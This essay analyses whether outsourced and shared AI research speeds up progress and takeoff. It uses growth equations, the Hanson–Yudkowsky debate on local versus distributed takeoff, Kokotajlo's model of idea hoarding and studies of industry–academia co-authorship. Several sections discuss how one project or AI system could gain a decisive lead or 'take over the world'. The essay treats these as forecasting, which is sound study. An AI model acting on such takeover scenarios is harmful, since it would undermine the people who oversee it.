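# Does outsourced AI research among interconnected organisations speed up AI progress and takeoff?

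## What outsourced AI research is, and what it would mean for it to speed up takeoff

Outsourced AI research is research that an AI developer uses but another organisation carried out. Here the term covers contracted work as well as work the developer neither ordered nor paid for, such as a published paper or a released model, because such work can save as much effort as a purchase. Frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are among the heaviest users. Their reliance on outside research raises the questions of whether it makes AI improve faster now and whether it changes how abruptly AI improves once AI systems do much of the research.

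### How research reaches a developer from outside

Some channels depend on an agreement. A developer can contract with a supplier, as AI companies do when they buy training data from Surge AI or Scale AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that those two firms could be a source for estimates of what AI companies spend on data. A developer can also fund university research, as OpenAI does through NextGenAI, a programme that began in 2025 and supports work at universities including Harvard and MIT. It can form a partnership, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2019, and gain access to the partner's models and methods. Or it can pay to use AI that another developer's research produced, as a start-up does when it writes its training code with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

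Other channels need no agreement between the two organisations. One is the publication of papers and code. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, which relates a language model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, and Cunningham and colleagues still treat it as the basic model of training four years later. Organisations can also share a finished product by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify, as the Allen Institute for AI did with its OLMo 3 family. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of its supplier Scale AI, and so gained some of that company's know-how.

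Some of these channels carry more knowledge than others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an extreme example to show that even a laboratory that publishes everything could be more open, since it could let outsiders listen in on its meetings through always-on webcams. He also observed that copying a freely available idea takes time and effort, so its originator keeps a head start. A rival therefore gains less from a paper on a training method than from the engineer who made the method work.

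### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with AI research to far exceeding humans at it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the usual mechanism as a loop: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. A takeoff is fast if the period is short. It is local if one organisation pulls far ahead of all others, and distributed if many organisations advance together by trading and copying improvements. (Which of the two to expect was a main point of dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

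The start of this period is hard to date. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, suggest using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. They propose that the handover from human to AI research begins when the elasticity of AI progress to the number of AI researchers first exceeds a tenth of its elasticity to the number of human researchers, and ends when the ratio exceeds nine tenths. They admit that these cut-offs are arbitrary, but the proposal shows that "speed up takeoff" can mean two things. Outside research could start the handover a year earlier without changing its length, or it could shorten the handover from the same starting date.

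### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that outside research speeds up AI can mean three things. The weakest version is that it raises today's pace of progress. A stronger version is that it makes the pace grow faster, so that each year's proportional gain exceeds the previous year's by more than it otherwise would. The strongest is that it pushes the field past the threshold of self-sustaining acceleration, where the pace keeps rising even if external inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed.

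Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. If a company buys a good dataset and finishes its next model two months early, that supports only the claim about today's pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplifying progress. A large enough research budget can produce fast progress without any amplification, and a field that has just crossed the threshold for self-amplification may still progress at an ordinary pace for a while.

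### The research equation

Several recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By one measure they give, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises.

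L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and here it has to include the outsiders. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, warns against fitting the equation to a single country, because nobody believes that Luxembourg grows only on ideas invented there. A single AI company is in much the same position. It is also hard to decide which research to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe how a team of economists gave up on the falling price of light as a case study because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and the team could not construct a research series that captured all the relevant work.

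The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort. Doubling the effort doubles the improvements if λ is 1, but yields only 41 percent more if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. This is why λ is also called the duplication exponent.

The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of A, or the "pace":

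pace = L^λ · A^(−β)

With β at 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the pace by 29 percent unless effort rises to compensate. Jones puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Even with the low β for chips, doubling the density of transistors took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period he describes as in the early 1970s.

Outside research can affect this equation in several ways. Extra people at a supplier or a university add to L. Published results let a company start from a higher A than its own staff could have reached. Sharing can also make the same number of people more productive because, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, shared methods and results reduce the work each contributor must repeat.

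### What a one-off gain does

Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, roughly the rates Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration, and λ and β are both 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. Outside research then raises effective effort by 20 percent, once, and stays at the same proportion afterwards, so total effort still triples each year but from a higher base. The equation gives this path.

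| Time after the gain | Pace, compared with no gain | Algorithmic efficiency, compared with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 9.5% higher | equal |
| 1 year | 5.3% higher | 8% higher |
| 3 years | 1.7% higher | 16% higher |
| 6 years | 0.3% higher | 19% higher |
| Long run | equal | 20% higher |

The speed-up fades because faster progress brings researchers to the harder problems sooner, until the added difficulty has cancelled the added effort. What remains is a lead of 20 percent in efficiency, worth about two months of progress when efficiency triples yearly. Jones gives a formula for the time in which half of such a speed-up disappears:

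half-life = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β · g*)

Here g₀ is the pace just after the gain and g* is the long-run pace. In this example the half-life is about 14 months. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same general result in a different growth model, where research efficiency shifts the long-run level and the transition to it, while lasting growth depends on population growth and the elasticities of idea production.

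A temporary boost to growth can still be large. American income per person has grown 2 percent a year since 1950, and Jones attributes about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, the only source of permanent growth in his model. He attributes most of the rest to changes that cannot go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. A long series of one-off gains from outside research could likewise matter a great deal over the few years that AI forecasters care about.

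For the pace itself to keep rising, the outside contribution has to grow faster than the effort it joins. The equation implies that

growth rate of the pace = λ · (growth rate of L) − β · pace

In the example the two terms start out equal, so the pace is constant. If an expanding network of suppliers and universities made total effort quadruple each year instead of triple, the pace would at first rise by about 14 percent a year, then level off once efficiency was quadrupling yearly. Even holding that pace would require effort to keep quadrupling, which no supply of human researchers could sustain for long.

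### What changes when AI does the research

All of this assumes that L comes from outside the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through what happens when AI supplies the research labour. The amount of labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the research equation gives

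dA/dt = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and the pace becomes C^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the pace of the next one, with no new staff or chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, and the comparison explains why the long-run result changes: the model now generates the growing workforce that Jones's version had to take from demography.

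Whether a one-off gain lasts then depends on a small difference between two exponents, λ and β. Suppose λ is 0.5 and outside research makes a fixed stock of computing power 20 percent more productive in research. The speed-up still fades if β is 0.6, stays at 9.5 percent permanently if β is 0.5, and grows if β is 0.4.

This version of the model treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of equally good researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord accepts that the model leaves out intelligence, but he regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. He also stresses that each cycle of the loop takes time, which limits how explosive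 the growth can become.

Extra outside effort alone does not change λ or β. It may bring the field to the threshold sooner if the feedback strengthens as AI becomes more capable, which Cunningham and colleagues think is likely, though they estimate that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Outside research can change the threshold condition itself only by altering the feedback, and Burtsev describes how it could. When one laboratory's AI-driven improvement raises a second laboratory's productivity, and part of the second's gain returns to the first, the group can amplify improvements even if no member could do so alone. This is a theoretical possibility, and its importance depends on how much passes between organisations. Still, it means that a channel that adds little labour could matter for takeoff if it carries improvements quickly.

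### Faster than what?

A claim that outsourcing speeds up research also needs a baseline for comparison. There are at least three: the developer does the same work in-house, the outside group does it but shares it only with the client, or nobody does it.

Suppose a company pays a university group to look for a cheaper way to train models. The group finds one in month 6 and publishes it, and the company and its two rivals adopt it at once. The company's own staff, who have better access to computing power, would have found and published it in month 4. If nobody had started the project, or if the result had stayed secret, any company without the method would have found it on its own in month 12.

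| | Client has the method | Rivals have the method | Effect of the outsourced, published project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | month 6 | month 6 | |
| Same work in-house, published | month 4 | month 4 | everyone 2 months slower |
| Same work kept secret | month 6 | month 12 | client unchanged, rivals 6 months faster |
| Work not done | month 12 | month 12 | everyone 6 months faster |

So the same project slowed the field down, sped up only the client's rivals, or sped up everyone, depending on what it is compared with. A manager deciding whether to hire or contract needs to compare it with doing the work in-house, and should also count what the in-house team would have had to drop, which the table leaves out. Someone asking what a cut in university funding would do needs to compare it with the work not being done at all, though other funders might step in.

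The comparison with secrecy bears most directly on whether takeoff is local or distributed. In the example, publication doesn't change when the leader gets the method, but it eliminates a six-month lead. Ord points out that AI-driven research would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, so a six-month lead could matter much more during takeoff than it does today.

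The example also assumes a fixed amount of research, but secrecy may affect that too. Bostrom distinguishes one developer choosing to be open from a general rule that pushes all developers towards openness. Both reduce duplicated effort. Under a general rule, however, companies may invest less in research whose results they cannot keep to themselves, and Bostrom could not say whether the net effect on progress would be positive or negative. He thought one developer sharing basic research would plausibly speed up progress, but he cited an economic model in which even a philanthropist's open research slows growth by crowding out too much private work.

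## Deciding whether to model takeoff in one organisation or across many

Before putting numbers into the research equation, a modeller has to decide whether A and L describe the methods and researchers of one company or of the whole field. A one-company model treats outside research as unaffected by anything the company does, so it misses any gains that come back from other organisations. In a field-wide model, an improvement at one company becomes part of the A that all companies build on, so those gains are included, but the model cannot represent one organisation pulling away from the rest.

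The fullest debate over whether to model takeoff in one organisation or across many was between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, on their shared blog in 2008.

### The 2008 exchange

*Engelbart as UberTool?* (Hanson, 2008) imagines a company whose staff improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and continue until they can take over the world. Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this of anyone that Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that computers could provide such tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argues that this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small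 ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson had made the general point two years earlier in *Two draft papers* (2006), a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky. He suggested that when knowledge builds up in many small compatible pieces, growth happens in "the largest system that can share such representations". For genes that system is the species, because sex spreads improvements within a species and hardly ever beyond it. For human know-how it is everyone who can talk, copy and trade. For an AI to take off in isolation, it would then have to be far better at producing knowledge and also share knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders. Hanson thought a modest advantage in internal sharing would not be enough, because a person already shares ideas within their own head much more easily than with anyone else, yet most innovation still comes from ideas that pass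 between people.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because its output feeds back into its ability to do research. In one of his examples, uploads, which are human minds that run as software, work ten thousand times faster than a person, so a lead of fifty minutes gives them almost a year of thinking time. If one state makes its uploads think 50 percent faster fifty minutes before anyone else does, they can find further improvements before its rivals have the original one. In the computing industry of 2008, a laboratory result like that meant much less because somebody still had to build a factory to use it. Yudkowsky said the example would fail if groups traded so much that most of the research each one benefited from came from outside, because a local advantage would then not cascade far.

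So the dispute depended on whether AI systems would trade improvements, which Yudkowsky expected them to find very hard. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, form their own concepts of it and build further knowledge on those concepts. Their thoughts are then in effect in different languages, even if both run the same code, and different architectures make the problem far worse. In 2008 a developer could get raw data, such as a database of chess games, but could not buy what one program had learned and plug it into another. It was easier to do the learning again. Yudkowsky expected code improvements to be hard to trade too, since a system can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system with a different design. He made exceptions for AIs that share a design and for broad insights such as a new general algorithm. But only AIs capable of doing AI theory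 could trade code improvements across different designs, and he thought a local takeoff would probably have started before many such AIs existed.

Hanson answered that new technologies begin in many styles and then converge on common standards, after which groups that share improvements beat loners who start from scratch. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its small, modular features. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the whole sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project would leave the others far behind. To do that, a project would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

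Each position therefore rests on a claim about how AI systems improve. Yudkowsky's requires improvements that are hard to transfer and large compared with whatever arrives from outside, while Hanson's requires common standards and progress in many small steps. Speed was a separate question, and even Hanson guessed that output would double every week to month after the next great economic transition. Yudkowsky added that a distributed takeoff could leave humans as far behind as a local one, because biological brains cannot install the improvements that AIs would be trading.

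### How lumpy AI progress is

Hanson's later writing concentrates on "lumpiness". Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with a colleague, describes this as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. A team that finds a big improvement might get well ahead, whereas missing a small one sets a rival back very little.

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to measure how lumpy a field's progress is, since bigger advances tend to collect more of them. In most disciplines, if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions fall on roughly the same lognormal curve, in which a few papers collect far more than the typical paper. An unusually lumpy field should have a more unequal curve, and Hanson predicted that machine learning would look ordinary. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind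 program that surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games, as evidence for his side. Hanson argued that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should not much change anybody's estimate of the overall distribution, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

This test has problems. Citations might track a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would have the same curve however lumpy its progress was. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely. Small advances can also add up to a sudden jump in what a technology does. The improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb produced no nuclear yield separately, but together they produced about 22 kilotons. An ordinary citation curve would be decent evidence that single papers rarely transform AI, but weak evidence that capabilities rise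 smoothly.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues for picturing advanced AI as a large set of services, each with a limited task, rather than as a single rational agent. One service might interpret a request, while others suggest an implementation, build and test a system, or monitor it in use. Learning how to do a task is a separate service from doing it. AI could then automate AI research without any system rewriting itself, because some services would develop and upgrade the others. By the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, the services would already provide superhuman general capability, so there would be little reason to build one. On this view, the natural unit to model is the whole network of services, from which a developer could buy research one step at a time.

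Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, points out that Drexler is discussing the lumpiness of tasks, while Hanson's own argument is about the lumpiness of innovation. He compares task lumpiness to the "make or buy" decision in economics. A firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its core choices or can't easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Similarly, AI services would form big lumps where splitting up the work is very inefficient.

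Some of the critics Hanson quotes expect a single unified agent to have an advantage over separate services. Rohin Shah argues that in deep learning, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, have tended to beat systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He thinks services might come sooner, but that a single agent would then outperform them at most tasks. Peter McCluskey worries that if people have to break "cure cancer" into narrower goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a unified agent. Hanson thinks such critics make the common beginner's mistake of overestimating how easy it is to build large software systems without much internal structure.

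Even if Shah is right, a large lump of tasks does not have to stay inside one organisation, because the owner of a general model can rent it to anyone. A renter gets the model's help with research but does not learn how the owner trained it, so the renter's A rises by less than the owner's did.

### Hoarding ideas and trading them

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, asked whether one project could still get far ahead if AI progress were gradual and spread over many projects. In his toy model, each project discovers ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard has access to the most ideas, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more ideas also speeds up discovery, its advantage grows.

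He also estimated, from his reading of history, that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

He later found that he had made a mistake in his own argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, which is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present stock of ideas. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, its rival has 100, and the leader's stock doubles every year. In one case, both keep all their ideas to themselves and the rival's stock also doubles every year. In the other, everybody can use 90 percent of the leader's new ideas, and the rival discovers nothing by itself.

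| | Everything hoarded | 90% of new ideas public |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's ideas after 3 years | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Rival's ideas after 3 years | 800 | 1,360 |
| Lead in ideas, at the start and after 3 years | 100, then 800 | 100, then 240 |
| Lead in time, at the start and after 3 years | 12 months, then 12 months | 8 months, then under 3 months |

So with most ideas public, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time falls by almost two thirds, to less than Kokotajlo's lower threshold of four months. In the long run the lead in time settles at

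lead = T · log₂(1 / (1 − s))

where T is the time in which the leader's stock doubles and s is the share of its new ideas that the rival never gets. With T at one year, a private share of 10 percent gives a lead of just under two months, 30 percent gives about six months and 50 percent gives a year. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably reach a dominant position. Faster progress shortens T and with it the lead in time, but the ratio between the two stocks stays at 1 / (1 − s). He left open which of the two measures matters for dominance.

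Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed a different premise. He argued that most projects trade for other people's *private* innovations and use them extensively. A project that refuses to trade has only public ideas and its own, while its competitors have those public ideas plus many of one another's private ones. It also gives up revenue that could have paid for computing power, energy and data, which he thought accounted for most AI progress. He argued that until a project is already a large part of the world economy, it grows faster by selling its products than by keeping them to itself.

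Kokotajlo replied that companies can live off investors or a parent company for years, as DeepMind did while losing about a billion dollars a year. A company can also sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This second reply seems stronger because the company earns an income while keeping its secret, although it still has to buy whatever it needs from others. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically, and the two disagreed less about governments than about companies. A government could tax a whole AI-driven economy to pay for a project that shares nothing.

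Kokotajlo's conclusion requires that a secretive project's ideas leak slowly and that the project keeps receiving money. Christiano's requires that isolation slows such a project more than the ideas it keeps secret speed it up.

### Openness and the gap between leaders

Sharing should speed up progress in the short run, since it avoids duplicated work and gives access to people whom secrecy or high prices would have excluded. Bostrom judges that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. The longer-term effects are harder to assess, partly because sharing narrows the gap between leading developers.

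Bostrom expects openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities to make competition tighter around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions. In a close race, he warns, winning may be incompatible with any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. He is more favourable towards openness about safety measures and developers' goals, which would plausibly benefit both people alive today and future generations.

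Bostrom cites "absorptive capacity" as one reason firms benefit from doing open research. This is the skill a company needs to understand and use the state of the art, and the company builds it by doing original research itself. A published result therefore helps people already working on similar problems the most, so publication should narrow the gaps among the leading companies more than the gap between them and everyone else. The need for absorptive capacity also limits outsourcing, because a company that bought all its research would gradually lose the ability to judge and use it.

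### Testing the arguments on the AI industry of 2025 and 2026

The adoption of test-time scaling, which means spending more computing power while a model works on a task, looks like a large lump of progress. Tillman (2026) attributes a likely speed-up in general AI progress to it. Developers achieved it mostly by training models to write out long chains of reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released its first model of this kind in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025, along with its weights and an account of the training method. This fits neither side of the 2008 debate well, since progress was lumpier than Hanson argued and spread faster than Yudkowsky's argument allows. It also suggests that lumpiness alone is a poor guide to whether to model one organisation or many, because a large insight that leaks within months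 produces an advance across many organisations.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so a training trick that works for one company has a good chance of working for another. He was less accurate about content. In 2008 he hoped that Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, might provide a basis for sharing content, but today's models learn from raw text, much as Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn from examples.

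Yudkowsky's barrier to trading learned knowledge still partly holds too. Developers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, but this generally works only if both were trained from the same earlier model, and companies mostly train new models without reusing old ones. They can get round the barrier by training one model on another's answers. The two models may represent an apple quite differently internally, but both can write about it in English. Methods also spread through papers, code and staff who change employers, none of which requires the models to represent knowledge in the same way.

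Drexler's picture fits the way developers buy training data from specialist suppliers and rent coding assistants from one another. It fits the products less well, because the same general model often writes software, translates and analyses documents, which is closer to what Shah predicted. The trade in AI services has developed around a few large, general models.

The evidence on hoarding is also mixed. Leading companies sell access to models without publishing the weights or the full training method, and some keep their best models for internal use. Companies can therefore earn revenue while keeping secrets, as Kokotajlo argued. But these companies also need customers, investors and chip suppliers, so hardly any of them could stop trading altogether, which is much of what Christiano's argument depends on.

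Nobody has tested whether transfers between organisations would keep up with research once AI does most of it. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still involve people and human institutions. Christiano expected AI-made improvements to resemble ordinary research, which firms could share as they share new training methods now. The transfers of 2025 and 2026 took place while people still directed most AI research, so they fit both expectations.

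The difference between those expectations could be very large. Suppose shared ideas take a time d to reach the rival, and the rest of the model stays the same. In the long run the leader's stock of ideas divided by the rival's is

ratio = 2^(d/T) / (1 − s)

With a private share s of 10 percent and a delay d of three months, the ratio is 1.3 if the leader's stock doubles every year, so the two are close. The ratio is 2.2 if the stock doubles every three months, and almost 9 if it doubles every month. It rises because research gets faster while copying takes as long as before, even though nobody becomes more secretive. If copying sped up in proportion, as Christiano's view would suggest, the ratio would stay at 1.3.

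The choice between modelling one organisation and modelling many thus depends partly on the speed of takeoff, which is one of the things a model should predict. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up with their own systems, and that commercial developers are likely to license out copies of theirs in the meantime. A modeller therefore has to start with a guess about speed and check afterwards that the result is consistent with it.

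### A rule for choosing the unit

Estimate s, d and T for the leading developer and calculate the ratio.

| Ratio | Unit to model |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | The whole field, with outsourced research as part of total effort |
| About 1.5 to 4 | Separate organisations with transfers between them |
| Above about 4 | The leader alone, with outside research as an external input |

The cut-offs are judgement calls. A ratio of 4 means the leader is two doublings ahead, so a rival's discoveries will probably add little to what the leader already knows. Any supplier the leader could not continue without belongs in the model, whatever the ratio is. The ratio needs recalculating whenever T changes, because a takeoff that starts out distributed can become local if research speeds up and copying does not.

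## Measuring outside research from publications

Whether to model AI research as one organisation or many depends on how much the leading developers rely on outsiders. Papers are the easiest evidence to start with because they name their authors and usually their authors' employers. Analysts can use papers to estimate how often companies work with universities, which universities they work with, and whose ideas other researchers take up. None of these estimates measures the pace of progress, because a count of papers is the same whether the papers halved the cost of training or changed nothing.

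### Turning author lists into shares

Assigning authors to organisations can take hours of manual work, even with software. For *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yamauchi and Katsurai collected 20,549 papers from the 2010 to 2023 meetings of AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. They used one program to extract affiliations from the PDFs and another to match each affiliation to a public registry of research organisations, so that different spellings of "University of California, Berkeley" counted as one institution. The registry also records which organisations are companies. For affiliations the program could not match, they compared three automatic methods and settled the disagreements by hand, which took about 35 hours. They called a paper joint if it had at least one academic and one company affiliation, and 1,919 papers (9 percent)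 met that definition.

Searching affiliations for keywords is quicker but can give a very different answer. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used 171 keywords, such as "Google", "tech" and "inc", and counted any paper with a match as involving industry. About a quarter of papers at AAAI and IJCAI matched. Yamauchi and Katsurai's totals imply only 11 percent for the same two conferences, even with company-only papers included. The years differ slightly, but the keywords probably explain much of the gap. "Tech" matches Georgia Tech, and "inc" matches Princeton unless the search is limited to whole words.

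An analyst also has to decide how to credit a paper with several authors. Suppose five academics and one company employee write a paper, with an academic as first author. It counts as a company paper if one company author is enough, an academic paper if only the first author counts, and one-sixth of a company paper if all six share the credit equally. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* that earlier studies mostly classified papers by their first author or by whether they had any company author, which hides joint work. A separate category for joint papers avoids this.

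### Comparing joint papers with chance

More joint papers need not mean that companies and universities are getting closer. Research teams have grown, and a bigger team is more likely to include both kinds of author by accident. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, correct for this with a Normalised Collaboration Index. They calculated it for each month from 2021 to 2025, using 127,065 AI papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review:

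index = observed share of joint papers / share expected under random mixing

Random mixing means drawing each paper's authors at random from a pool of all authors while keeping the team sizes as they were. If p_A is the academic share of the pool and p_I is the company share, a team of k authors is all academic with probability p_A^k and all company with probability p_I^k. Its chance of being joint is therefore

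1 − p_A^k − p_I^k

(The published formula has extra terms for authors whose affiliation is unknown, but these cancel because the pool excludes such authors.) The expected share is the average of this chance over all the month's papers. An index of 1 means there are as many joint papers as random mixing would produce, and an index below 1 means there are fewer.

To fill the pool, Maganur and Kejriwal count everyone on an academic paper as an academic and everyone on a company paper as a company author. They split the authors of joint papers half and half. Here is the calculation for an invented month with six papers and 20 authors:

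| Paper | Authors | Label | Chance of being joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | academic | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | academic | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4 | academic | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4 | academic | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | company | 0.56 |
| 6 | 4 | joint | 0.68 |

The academic papers have 13 authors and the joint paper adds 2 academic authors, so p_A is 15/20, or 0.75, and p_I is 0.25. The expected share of joint papers is the average of the last column, 0.59. One paper in six is joint, so the observed share is 0.17 and the index is 0.17 / 0.59, or 0.28.

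In the real data the index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, and it stayed below 1 in every month. Its median was 0.29 for papers on language, 0.27 for machine learning and 0.21 for human-computer interaction, the only one of these fields in which it rose. (The value for December 2025 was 0.006, but only because the data for that month were incomplete.)

The invented month also shows how sensitive the index is. If the joint paper had three academics and one company author, the half-and-half rule would overstate the company share of the pool, and the correct index would be 0.33. Adding a seventh paper, with four authors whose employers nobody can identify, lowers the index to 0.24, because the paper counts in the total but cannot count as joint. If it was a joint paper, the correct index is 0.43.

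Missing affiliations are a large problem in the real data too. Maganur and Kejriwal used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label each paper from its affiliations, then used e-mail domains in a second pass where the affiliations were unclear. The second pass raised accuracy from 87 to 93 percent on 100 papers that they checked by hand. But the model still could not classify about a third of the full set, so they inspected 50 unclassified papers from each year and used the results to reassign the rest.

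| Year | Affiliation unknown | Joint share before reassignment | Joint share after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 20% | 27% |
| 2022 | 30% | 22% | 27% |
| 2023 | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| 2024 | 29% | 19% | 25% |
| 2025 | 37% | 17% | 28% |

Before reassignment, joint work seems to decline after 2022. After reassignment, the joint share is roughly flat, and the monthly index rises to between about 0.33 and 0.47. The reassigned figures are uncertain, though. Of the 50 papers inspected for 2025, 30 percent were joint, but with so small a sample the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent. That puts the joint share of all 2025 papers between 23 and 32 percent.

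Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that the divide between universities and companies is deepening. Their figures are better evidence that a divide exists than that it is deepening, since they found no sustained trend in the overall index. One would also expect an index below 1 for almost any two groups of workplaces, because people mostly write papers with their colleagues. Researchers at two universities on different continents, for example, would also score far below 1.

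A single index of mixing cannot show whether companies rely on academics more than academics rely on companies, so it is more useful to look at each side separately. In the reassigned figures for 2025, 76 percent of papers with a company author also had an academic author, but only 30 percent of papers with an academic author also had a company author. The percentages for 2021 were almost the same. So companies depend heavily on academics for the research they publish, while most academic research involves no company.

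### Why other studies found growth, then decline

At AAAI and IJCAI, the share of joint papers was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose to a peak around 2020 or 2021, and had fallen by 2023. This is compatible with the arXiv results, because Maganur and Kejriwal's data begin near the peak and so miss the rise. Joint papers can also become more common while their index stays flat or falls, if growing teams raise the expected share at least as quickly. On arXiv, the average number of authors per paper rose from 4.4 in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025.

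A count of joint papers by companies and universities at AAAI and IJCAI includes only work that the conferences' reviewers accepted, and it misses papers published elsewhere. A fall in the count could mean that companies and universities were working together less, or that they were sending their joint work to other venues.

Li and colleagues studied 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that industry involvement differed widely between fields. In web and information retrieval research, 40 to 60 percent of papers involved industry throughout the period. In machine learning, the share dropped to 11 percent in 2020–24. They suggest that companies had shifted their attention to large language models and built their own research teams. If so, the drop would matter here because training methods are a large part of what frontier companies need.

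Missing affiliations in the data could explain the 11 percent too. Li and colleagues also found that in 2020–24 only 5 percent of pairs of co-authors in machine learning worked in different countries, far below the share in the other fields. They attribute this to worsening relations between the United States and China. But missing affiliations would lower both figures, and the database they used lists no institution for the first author on some very well-known papers, including the one that introduced PyTorch, a widely used programming library for machine learning. Someone would need to check a sample of the papers by hand before treating the 11 percent as evidence that companies had withdrawn.

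| Source | Papers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–23 | academic and company affiliation | 9% joint overall, with a peak around 2020–21 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints, 2021–25 | joint papers, compared with random mixing | index well below 1, with no sustained trend |
| Li and colleagues | 13 conferences, 2000–24 | any company keyword | up in most fields, but down to 11% in machine learning |

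### Partners and concentration

A co-authorship network shows whether companies work with many partners or a few, which a share of joint papers does not. Each organisation is a point, and the line between two organisations is weighted by the number of papers they wrote together. Yamauchi and Katsurai drew such a network and kept only lines with a weight above five. Microsoft and its laboratories had strong links to Tsinghua and Peking universities, while Alibaba worked mostly with Zhejiang University. Google and Meta did not appear, although Meta had 98 joint papers and Google 57. They may have spread their work over so many partners that no link passed the cut-off.

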